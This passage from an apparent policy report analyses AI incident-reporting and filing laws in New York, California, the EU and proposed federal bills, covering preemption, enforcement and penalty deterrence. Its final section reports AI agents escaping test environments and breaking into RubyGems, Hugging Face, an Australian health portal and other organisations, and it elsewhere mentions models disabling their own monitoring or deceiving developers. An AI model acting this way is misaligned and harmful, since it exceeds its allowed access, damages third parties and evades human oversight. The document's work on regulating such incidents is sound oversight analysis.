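AI rules have changed more often than developers have moved. Companies' influence on those changes is harder to establish. New York's governor asked for the amendments there, Colorado's leaders wanted a different act before xAI sued, and the publicly documented pressure in Utah came from the White House. Companies may have had more influence than this record suggests, because private lobbying leaves few traces, or less, because officials who already wanted weaker rules would have welcomed their arguments.

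Companies have responded to strict rules by withholding models from Europe. The main obstacle in those cases was a limit on how they could use personal data, which can cost far more to comply with than a filing duty, so the European delays are a poor guide to how developers will react to filing duties.

There are too few developers for their decisions so far to rule out many future departures. If each of five large developers independently had a 45 percent chance of leaving a strict jurisdiction during the period, all five would still stay about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5 = 0.05). In the two-state game, a state whose neighbour had lighter rules had reason to weaken its own once more than 37.5 percent of sites would move. If each developer had a 37.5 percent chance of leaving, all five would stay nearly 10 percent of the time. Developers also watch one another and hire the same law firms,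 so five similar decisions provide less evidence than five independent ones.

There is even less evidence about duties tied to the place of training, because the main laws either apply wherever developers sell or have no territorial clause. The record also leaves out any new laboratory that quietly chose Texas over California, and any bill that a legislator never introduced for fear of losing a data centre. New York's public list of registered developers will show one kind of departure after 1 January 2027, since a company that withdraws from the state should eventually disappear from the list.

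## Accepting another authority's filing and setting a common minimum

The example developer must file separate reports with New York, California and Illinois if its model disables its own monitoring. To cut this duplication, an authority can accept a report that the developer has already filed elsewhere, or a higher level of government can set one rule for everyone. Either could bring back the arbitrage that the present laws prevent. A developer that can satisfy New York by filing elsewhere may look for the most convenient place to file, and a single national rule may be weak.

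### New York's clause on federal reports

Under substituted compliance, a regulator accepts that meeting another authority's requirement counts as meeting its own. New York allows this for incident reports, but only when the other authority is federal. Section 1422 of the act, in the New York State Senate's text, sets safeguards for its use.

New York's office may adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow, so a developer can't decide for itself that some federal form is close enough. The federal rule must require incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, New York's, which prevents the office from using the clause to lower the standard. The rule must also be intended to deal with catastrophic risk. This excludes rules with other purposes, such as the securities rule that requires listed American companies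 to tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days.

A developer that wants to use the federal rule has to declare this to the office. Otherwise, a company that missed New York's deadline could later claim that it had been following the federal rule all along.

Whenever the developer reports to the federal authority, it must send New York a copy at the same time. Otherwise the state would learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to pass the report on, and the federal government has spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

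If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates New York's act. The state's attorney general can then sue even if federal officials do nothing. This matters most for guidance documents, which normally aren't binding, because a developer that opts to follow a designated one becomes legally required to do so in New York.

Under the same provision, a developer could violate New York's act despite meeting the state's own 72-hour deadline. Suppose the designated federal rule allows 48 hours, and the example developer chooses to follow that rule but reports after 60. On a literal reading, it has violated New York's act. It might accept that risk in order to write one report instead of two.

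Finally, the office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions. A future federal administration therefore can't weaken New York's standard by weakening the federal one. The protection works slowly, though, because a developer remains in compliance until the office revokes the regulation that made the designation. New York agencies normally have to allow 60 days for public comment on a rule change, although they can adopt emergency rules faster. The legislature could make a designation lapse automatically when the federal rule changes. Developers would then sometimes be unsure which rule applied, but that seems a smaller problem than two months without an adequate rule.

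The clause reduces a developer's paperwork but doesn't change its regulator. New York still receives the report, charges the assessment and collects the quarterly summaries, so the clause gives a developer hardly any reason to prefer one authority to another.

New York could safely extend the same procedure to other states. Illinois's 72-hour rule would probably pass the equivalence test, but California's 15-day rule would not. This would reduce the developer's work only slightly, since it would still have to send New York a copy, but it would no longer need lawyers to check two sets of wording during an emergency.

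### California's clause and OpenAI's letter

California's SB 53 has nearly the same procedure, and New York's drafters evidently started from it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is equivalent or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow that rule, and breaking the rule counts as a breach of California's law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets that standard.

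California does not require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, so if its office designated a federal rule, a developer could report only to the federal government. California's attorney general could still sue over a late report, but would first have to find out that an incident had occurred. The state's annual report on incidents would also be incomplete. New York's version is better because it requires copies, and California could add that requirement without changing anything else.

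OpenAI had asked California for a much broader provision. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, about seven weeks before he signed SB 53, the company proposed that California treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI had a reasonable point about duplication, and the EU code is stricter than California's law in some respects. For example, only the EU code covers a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

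But the proposal had none of the safeguards described above. A signature would have been enough, even if the commitments didn't match California's requirements. The incident reports would have gone to Brussels, which may not pass confidential material to California without a formal agreement. A federal safety agreement might have required no incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can leave it.

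OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had an agreement with the federal centre's predecessor, so it would have complied with California's law from the first day without doing anything new.

SB 53 as enacted accepts only federal rules, and only for incident reporting. A legislature could also accept a foreign or voluntary framework, one duty at a time. For example, California could accept a report written for the EU code if the developer sent California a copy and the code covered that type of incident. California would still need its own rule for a model that deceives its developer without causing harm, since the European categories don't clearly include that.

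### Floors and ceilings

Congress can also override, or preempt, state laws. Floor preemption overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal standard, while ceiling preemption overrides stricter ones too.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. This limit is invented, but the state limits in the table are real.

| | No federal law | Federal ceiling of 7 days | Federal floor of 7 days |
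|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 7 days | 72 hours |
| California | 15 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Texas | No duty | 7 days | 7 days |

Both versions raise the standard in California and Texas and remove the option of having no filing duty, the option that caused the problem in the two-state game. Their effects differ only in New York, where a ceiling would give the example developer four more days and prevent the state from returning to 72 hours without permission from Congress.

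A ceiling prevents arbitrage slightly better than a floor, because a developer gains nothing by moving between states with identical rules. A floor leaves some difference between New York and everywhere else. But a developer would have to give up its New York customers to benefit from that difference, so it has little reason to move, and the extra uniformity is a weak reason to prefer a ceiling.

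A federal floor lets a state pass a stricter law if the federal rule turns out to be inadequate or nobody enforces it. Under a ceiling, the state has to persuade Congress to act. The federal reporting rule of 2023 lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it. A president can't revoke a statute this way, but an administration can be slow to write the regulations the statute depends on, or decline to sue anyone who violates it.

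### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. States could still have regulated how people use those systems.

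On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the freeze. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In the letter, which Broadband Breakfast quoted, they warned that the tech industry would "weaponize" the provision in court.

The two members of Congress then split up the draft and introduced its rules for frontier developers on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, seven weeks of consultation narrowed the preemption.

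The new clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, which would have frozen a wide range of state laws for three years. Section 9(b) of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over what their own agencies buy. But section 9 has no expiry date, so it would permanently override the state rules it covers.

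Those few include all three laws compared in this reference. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. A state could argue from the word "new" that a law passed before the federal one imposes no new obligation. It would probably lose, because the word "enforce" appears in the same sentence of the clause and the summary names these three laws.

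New York would lose almost everything it collects. The incident reports clearly fall within section 9, and the quarterly summaries count as disclosures to a state about catastrophic risk. The definition of auditing also includes registration that a state requires as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if it relates to reducing catastrophic risk. If that covers New York's disclosure statement, the state would probably lose the assessment too, and its new office would have no filings to read or developers to bill.

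In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. New York would then still get much of the information, but it would go to a prosecutor instead of the office the state set up to study the reports.

The federal duties are fairly strict. Developers would have 72 hours, as in New York, to report an incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The list of incidents is longer than New York's because it includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model even when nobody is hurt. Large developers would also have to register, send quarterly summaries of internal risks and undergo annual audits. In the same press release, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" but said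 it still had flaws. The institute had earlier argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written and recommended narrower preemption.

So a ceiling would not have lowered the standard on the day it took effect, at least on paper. The problems are with timing and coverage.

Section 9 has no starting date, so on a plain reading it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The under secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would not have to register or commission an audit for a year. For up to six months, developers might not have to report incidents to anyone, because states could no longer require reports and the federal government would have no way to receive them. Congress could fix this by delaying section 9 until the federal system was running.

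The bill would also change coverage by defining a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This would cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion and earns $100 million, which the states' $500 million revenue test excludes. But a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $300 million on AI would be large under the state laws and not under the federal one. Such a company could exist because, at the prices assumed earlier for the example developer, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $280 million. Under a ceiling, it would still report incidents, but no authority could require its quarterly summaries. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

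### The proposed floor and the bill's status

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan's office published a new summary that changed the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor. The federal law would override state laws that protect the public less than it does, but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the stated aim as "to create a federal floor."

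A floor needs a test for deciding which state laws are stronger, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would apply it. The minimum wage, the best-known American floor, is easy to compare because $15 an hour is plainly more than $7.25. Filing duties are harder to compare because they have several parts, and a state can be stricter on one and weaker on another. New York has the same deadline as the July text of the federal bill but a shorter list of incidents. If a court compared only the two incident rules, New York's might count as weaker and be preempted, even under a floor meant to protect it. If the court compared the whole acts, it would have to weigh New York's incident list against its registration duty, and the result would depend more on the court's preferences than on law.

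Federal medical-privacy rules preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and define the term item by item. For instance, a state law counts as more stringent if it gives patients more access to their own records. An AI bill could likewise separately preserve each shorter deadline, longer list of incidents or lower coverage threshold. Compliance would be tedious but predictable, because the developer would have to meet the strictest version of each element.

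The bill is a long way from becoming law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and the new text was not public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

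If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters must reintroduce it. The new House leadership seems more open to a federal minimum that states may exceed than to a ceiling that they may not. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking Democratic post, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill that sets a minimum.

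Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. President Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could veto a bill that sets a common minimum. Overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A compromise closer to the July text is therefore possible, and a state writing its own law now should assume that it may be in force for years.

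Federal legislation might still require developers to make more than one federal filing. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If Congress passed both bills, the example developer could have to report the same event to two federal departments, under different deadlines and definitions.

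### The dispute over different state rules

The industry's main argument for preemption is that 50 sets of rules cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

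The estimate is weak evidence, especially about filing duties. About $561 billion of it, or more than 90%, is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption less than the economist assumed, most of the saving disappears.

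It also covers every kind of state AI law, and very few of those laws concern frontier developers. Suppose five large developers would each save $5 million a year, the amount assumed earlier for the example developer, for each of the three state laws they escaped. The total would be $75 million a year, or $750 million over ten years, which is about 0.13 percent of $600 billion.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a public debate on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He pointed to laws that contradict one another, such as those requiring websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He also warned that small companies might leave states where compliance was too hard.

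Neither problem is serious for frontier filings. A developer that reports to every authority within 72 hours meets every state's ordinary deadline, and smaller developers owe the authorities only incident reports. But in the first days of an incident, the engineers who should be repairing a model may have to answer four authorities' questions about it. A common form would remove most of that extra work without preemption.

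Supporters of preemption also argue that waiting makes things worse because state laws grow further apart, a point Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, made in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). But the frontier laws have mostly converged. New York and Illinois both adopted California's definitions almost unchanged. The main exception is Illinois's audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act now contains a similar one. This supports letting states legislate, since Congress might not have included an audit without an example to copy.

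Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill failed under White House pressure, said in the same debate that states are "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. He objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no time limit.

Fiefia also conceded that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he wanted states to keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Incident reports and risk summaries concern those catastrophic risks, so under this division a good federal filing law would be welcome. The argument is about what states may do if the federal law isn't good enough.

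Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Courts would then override a state law only where a company could not obey both laws, or where the state law obstructed the federal one. This would give companies most of the uniformity they want, because states rarely pass stricter laws when the national one is already strict.

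For filing duties, a minimum that states can exceed seems better than a ceiling. A stricter state deadline adds little burden, and the ability to tighten a rule is valuable while nobody knows which reports will prove useful. The case for a ceiling is stronger for rules on how a company must build its models, since it can't easily train a different model for each state.

### One supervisor for the European Union

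The EU has gone further towards a single authority than any American proposal. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission may supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it must give the work to its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, but can't open their own cases under these provisions.

The Act also largely prevents member states from setting stricter rules. Its first recital explains that they can't restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act itself allows them to. A member state couldn't shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to two days or lengthen it to two months.

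This removes the kind of choice OpenAI had under data protection law, where it changed its lead regulator by opening an Irish subsidiary. Member states have no office of their own for this role, so they can't compete by offering a friendlier one.

Central supervision has a drawback, though. In the WhatsApp case, a board of all the national authorities made Ireland raise its proposed fine. No such board can overrule the AI Office if it is too lenient with a developer. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the office must consider the alert, but the Commission decides whether to act. The Commission also conducts trade talks with the United States, where most of these developers are based, so it may have reasons to be lenient that a national data protection authority would not have.

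A possible remedy is to keep one supervisor but let other authorities see the files and object. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by letting state attorneys general who opted in read the reports and sue. The federal attorney general could halt a state's case by bringing one over the same violations, but the state's case could resume if a court dismissed the federal one without settling the dispute. This gives developers a single place to file and lets someone else act when the main authority doesn't. However, a developer might be sued by a state that interprets the federal rules differently from the federal government.

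### Certifying whole countries

No authority stands above the United States, the EU and China as the Commission stands above France. As a substitute, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that countries set up an international AI organisation to define minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. It would certify countries, rather than individual companies, after checking whether each country's laws and agencies met the standards.

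Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both restrictions to be certified itself. That would make it hard for a country to trade freely with members while buying AI from a place with no rules.

They drew on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already rates other countries' aviation regulators. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had reformed its aviation law. Being restricted for their government's failings gave the airlines a reason to lobby for stricter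 supervision.

The Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a country was listed. Listed countries often have other economic troubles, so the listing may not explain all of that fall.

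Developers seem to have a strong incentive to stay in certified countries. Even if members of the scheme bought only 5 percent of the example developer's output, at a 30 percent margin it would lose $300 million a year by moving to an uncertified country ($20 billion × 0.05 × 0.30), far more than it could save on filing. A fairly small group of countries could therefore deter developers from moving to avoid filing, if its members really would shut out uncertified AI.

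Members would find it easy to block models from a small country that stayed out, but very hard to block those from a large one. If the United States joined and a minor data-centre host did not, members could block the host's models with little disruption. If the United States stayed out, the EU would have to take American models away from its own hospitals, banks and software companies. European leaders would be more likely to grant an exemption, and other countries would then ask for one too. The EU and its partners would have some leverage over inputs, because a Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, but using it against the United States would start a trade war over reporting rules.

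If China stayed out, members would lose less, since they depend less on Chinese AI services. However, Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and customs officers can't stop people from downloading them. The ban would be even harder to enforce on goods made with uncertified models. An inspector can see that a phone contains a Chinese chip, but not that an engineer used an uncertified model to design its casing. The ban would work best for online services with a known supplier, but a law based on sales already works for those without any international organisation.

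Countries that have no frontier developers or already have filing laws would be the most willing to join. The first group would give up nothing, and the EU and South Korea, which are in the second, would have to change little. China also requires AI companies to file with the government, but mainly to control the content their services provide to the public, so other members might dispute whether its system met the standard.

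The United States couldn't easily qualify as a whole at present, because only three states require frontier developers to report incidents. A developer working only in Texas might not have to report to anyone. A federal minimum would solve that problem and still let New York require more. It would also give foreign regulators one set of American rules to compare with their own, which they would need before accepting American reports in place of local ones.

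## Finding missing filings and penalising them

A developer that ignores a filing duty can gain as much as one that moves away to avoid it, and it keeps all its customers. An authority can deter this non-compliance only if it has a fair chance of noticing the missing filing and the penalty is larger than the gain. Missing filings are hard to notice because the authority receives nothing to alert it.

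### Lists, rivals and published documents

Anyone can check for missing registrations by comparing New York's public list of registered developers with the companies selling advanced models in the state. If OpenAI were missing, people would notice, because it sells products there and newspapers report on its revenue. The comparison would not reveal a trading firm that had trained a large model for its own use and never mentioned it. The list also names companies rather than models, so readers can't learn from it what a registered developer has yet to release.

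Other developers have a reason to report a missing firm, because they pay its share of the office's costs. In the earlier example of five equal shares, if one developer never registered, each of the other four would save $500,000 a year by telling the office.

Once a developer has registered, the office knows when to expect its quarterly summaries. Current guidance makes them due 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. But a developer has to summarise only "any assessment" it has made, so one that files nothing may have made none. The office could ask developers to submit a short statement when they have made no assessments, so that a quarter with no submission always meant a missing filing. This method can't find missing incident reports, because they have no regular due date.

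Regulators can also check filings in other jurisdictions. The EU's threshold is a tenth of New York's, so a company that has notified the EU of a model but hasn't registered in New York may be above the first threshold and below the second. It may also have too little revenue, or no model in New York. If none of these explanations holds, it should have registered.

On 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent binding requests for information to more than 30 developers that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office could find these developers because the EU AI Act requires them to publish the summaries, so anyone can see when one is missing. New York's filings are confidential, but the state could make missing ones visible too by listing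 the date of each developer's latest quarterly summary, which would reveal no secrets.

A technical paper can help an official estimate whether a foreign model passes a threshold. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The architecture method then gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24

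operations for the main training run, about a third of the EU threshold. A company that wants to hide a model's size can leave these numbers out, and an unreleased model usually has no paper. New York's own transparency reports fall due only when a developer deploys a model.

### Whistleblowers

For an unreleased model, employees are often a regulator's only source of information besides the developer itself. The EU's whistleblower tool lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel. The AI Office's general complaints tool is not anonymous and does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

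New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for workers at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. An engineer can use it to report an incident without knowing whether the company has reported it, because officials can check the state's files. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

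Regulators cannot rely on whistleblowers to find every missing filing. Whistleblowers risk their careers, and an employee in Hangzhou may risk more. If only a small team knows about a secret training run, an anonymous source is also easy to guess.

### The 2024 plan to use cloud providers

Cloud companies know which customers rent large numbers of chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records of this use, verify what developers tell the government and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules.

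The records would be useful even if the cloud company never saw the model. If the example developer rented the 100,000 chips for its 52-day training run, a regulator could calculate from the bill alone that the chips could have performed at most 4.5 × 10^26 operations. The run would pass the state threshold if the chips achieved more than about 22 percent of that maximum.

The bill doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or using one to answer users' questions. Heim and colleagues thought that cloud companies could probably tell the two apart using basic technical data on how the chips ran. The companies could not confirm what data a model learned from, or which safety tests the developer ran, without access to the customer's code and data.

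The US government had started in this direction. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a powerful model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, signed another on 23 January directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. The department is not known to have issued a final rule, and the three state laws require developers, not cloud companies, to file.

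Reviving the plan would leave two gaps. First, some developers own their data centres, so a company under suspicion would be keeping its own records. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover in-house computing too, but an authority would then need its own inspectors or an auditor. Second, they warned that developers could move their work to countries with less oversight unless many governments joined.

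| Source | Foreign model on sale | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Public lists | Whether a known company has registered | Little or nothing |
| Filings elsewhere | Size or incidents, if the authorities may share them | Internal risks, where another authority requires summaries |
| Published documents | Sometimes enough to estimate compute | Usually nothing |
| Whistleblowers | Details that only staff know | Often the only outside source |
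| Cloud records | The customer and a limit on its compute, if the provider must answer | The same, unless the developer owns the data centre |

### Who can punish a developer, and how

New York divides enforcement between two offices. One of them, DIGIT, can charge a developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. Under section 1428 in the New York State Senate's text, it can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed."

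*Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the attorney general sue for larger sums, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The grounds are missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

The section applies only to large frontier developers, so the act sets no penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident. The attorney general might instead use the office's broad authority over unlawful business conduct, but would first have to persuade a court that it applies.

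On 17 November 2026, James announced a team for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Its incoming leader is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI and was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

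The unit will divide its time between frontier developers and other work. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's priorities. It is unclear how the state will treat companies that fail to register. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported that a spokesperson declined to give details when the registration portal opened.

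The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example developer, 3 percent is $600 million. The AI Office can also demand documents, test models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began, and that the Commission can cut off a company's access to the EU market.

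Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than the fine. If the EU provided 20 percent of the example developer's revenue at a 30 percent margin, each month of exclusion would cost it $100 million in profit, and six months of lost profit would equal the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also said that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

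New York also makes filing and paying a condition of operating in the state, but section 1428 provides only monetary penalties, so the state would probably have to ask a court to stop a developer's sales there. If New York customers bring in $200 million a year in profit, the lower of the earlier estimates, a one-week order would cost the developer about $3.8 million, ten times as much as a full year of daily penalties.

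### How likely discovery has to be

A developer that doesn't register saves its assessment for certain but pays the penalty only if someone discovers it. The penalty deters a company that cares only about expected cost when

chance of discovery > assessment avoided ÷ amount due on discovery

Suppose the assessment is $2 million, as in the example with five equal shares, and the developer stays unregistered for exactly one year. Assume too that DIGIT charges the full daily penalty, and that "an amount equal to the assessments owed" means the unpaid assessment itself, collected once. If the office discovers the developer, it owes

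365 × $1,000 + $2,000,000 = $2.365 million

The penalty deters only if the chance of discovery is above 2 ÷ 2.365, or about 85 percent. If the attorney general also wins $1 million, the developer owes $3.365 million and the threshold falls to about 59 percent. The lower threshold assumes that a court treats the disclosure statement as a document the developer had to "transmit" and imposes the maximum.

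The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the developer owes the assessment and then the same amount again as a penalty.

| | Assessment collected once | Assessment plus an equal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT's penalties alone | $2.365 million due; 85 percent | $4.365 million due; 46 percent |
| With $1 million from the attorney general's action | $3.365 million due; 59 percent | $5.365 million due; 37 percent |

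The stricter reading seems better. The daily penalty applies to missing or false statements but not to late payment. If the office could collect the assessment only once, a developer that filed and then refused to pay would therefore lose nothing by waiting. The section's penalties also come on top of "any other penalty or liability", which could include the assessment. Until a court or regulation settles the point, the office would be safer planning on the weaker reading.

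The difference hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, because the public list makes discovery nearly certain and even the weakest version should deter them. If the secretive trading firm has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, its expected cost is between $473,000 and about $1.1 million, depending on the reading and on what the attorney general does, and it does better by hiding in every case.

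The daily penalty also matters less as the assessment grows. If the department set shares by revenue, DIGIT's penalties, on the weaker reading, would deter a company that owed $6 million only if its chance of discovery were at least 94 percent. For a company that owed $50,000, a 12 percent chance would be enough. A legislature could fix this by making the penalty a multiple of the assessment. To deter a developer with a 25 percent chance of discovery from avoiding a $2 million assessment, the total due would have to exceed $8 million, so the penalty would have to be more than three times the assessment.

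The sum so far counts only the fee. If the example developer also sent no reports, it would save $5 million a year under the earlier assumptions. On the weaker reading, a penalty of $3.365 million would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

The attorney general could ask for more by treating each missed quarterly summary as a separate violation. Four would cost up to $10 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). DIGIT's penalties would bring the total to $12.365 million, and a 40 percent chance of discovery would then be enough. But the total would be much lower if a court decided that a "subsequent" violation is one that follows a judgment on the first, as it might.

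New York's maximum penalty of $1 million is probably too small to make developers report a serious incident. If reporting one would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, the penalty wouldn't deter it from staying silent even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would deter it if the chance of discovery were at least just over 3 percent. If developers expected only a tenth of that fine, the chance would have to be 33 percent, so the deterrent depends on how the Commission uses its power. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and civil-society groups made a similar point in a letter to the Commission before enforcement began.

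These calculations leave out legal bills and damage to a company's reputation, both of which make hiding less attractive. They also assume that everyone agrees a filing was due, but people often disagree about whether an incident had to be reported.

### Incidents that fall outside the definition

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, flooded RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Some attempted to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

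A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report with the EU about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

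Another OpenAI model broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI says this happened in June. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 July. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a general government address. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

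Maarten Herbosch's October 2026 LawAI article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why the EU duty is uncertain in these cases. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If "property" means only physical objects, as it appears to, a model can steal passwords from a website without causing a serious incident.

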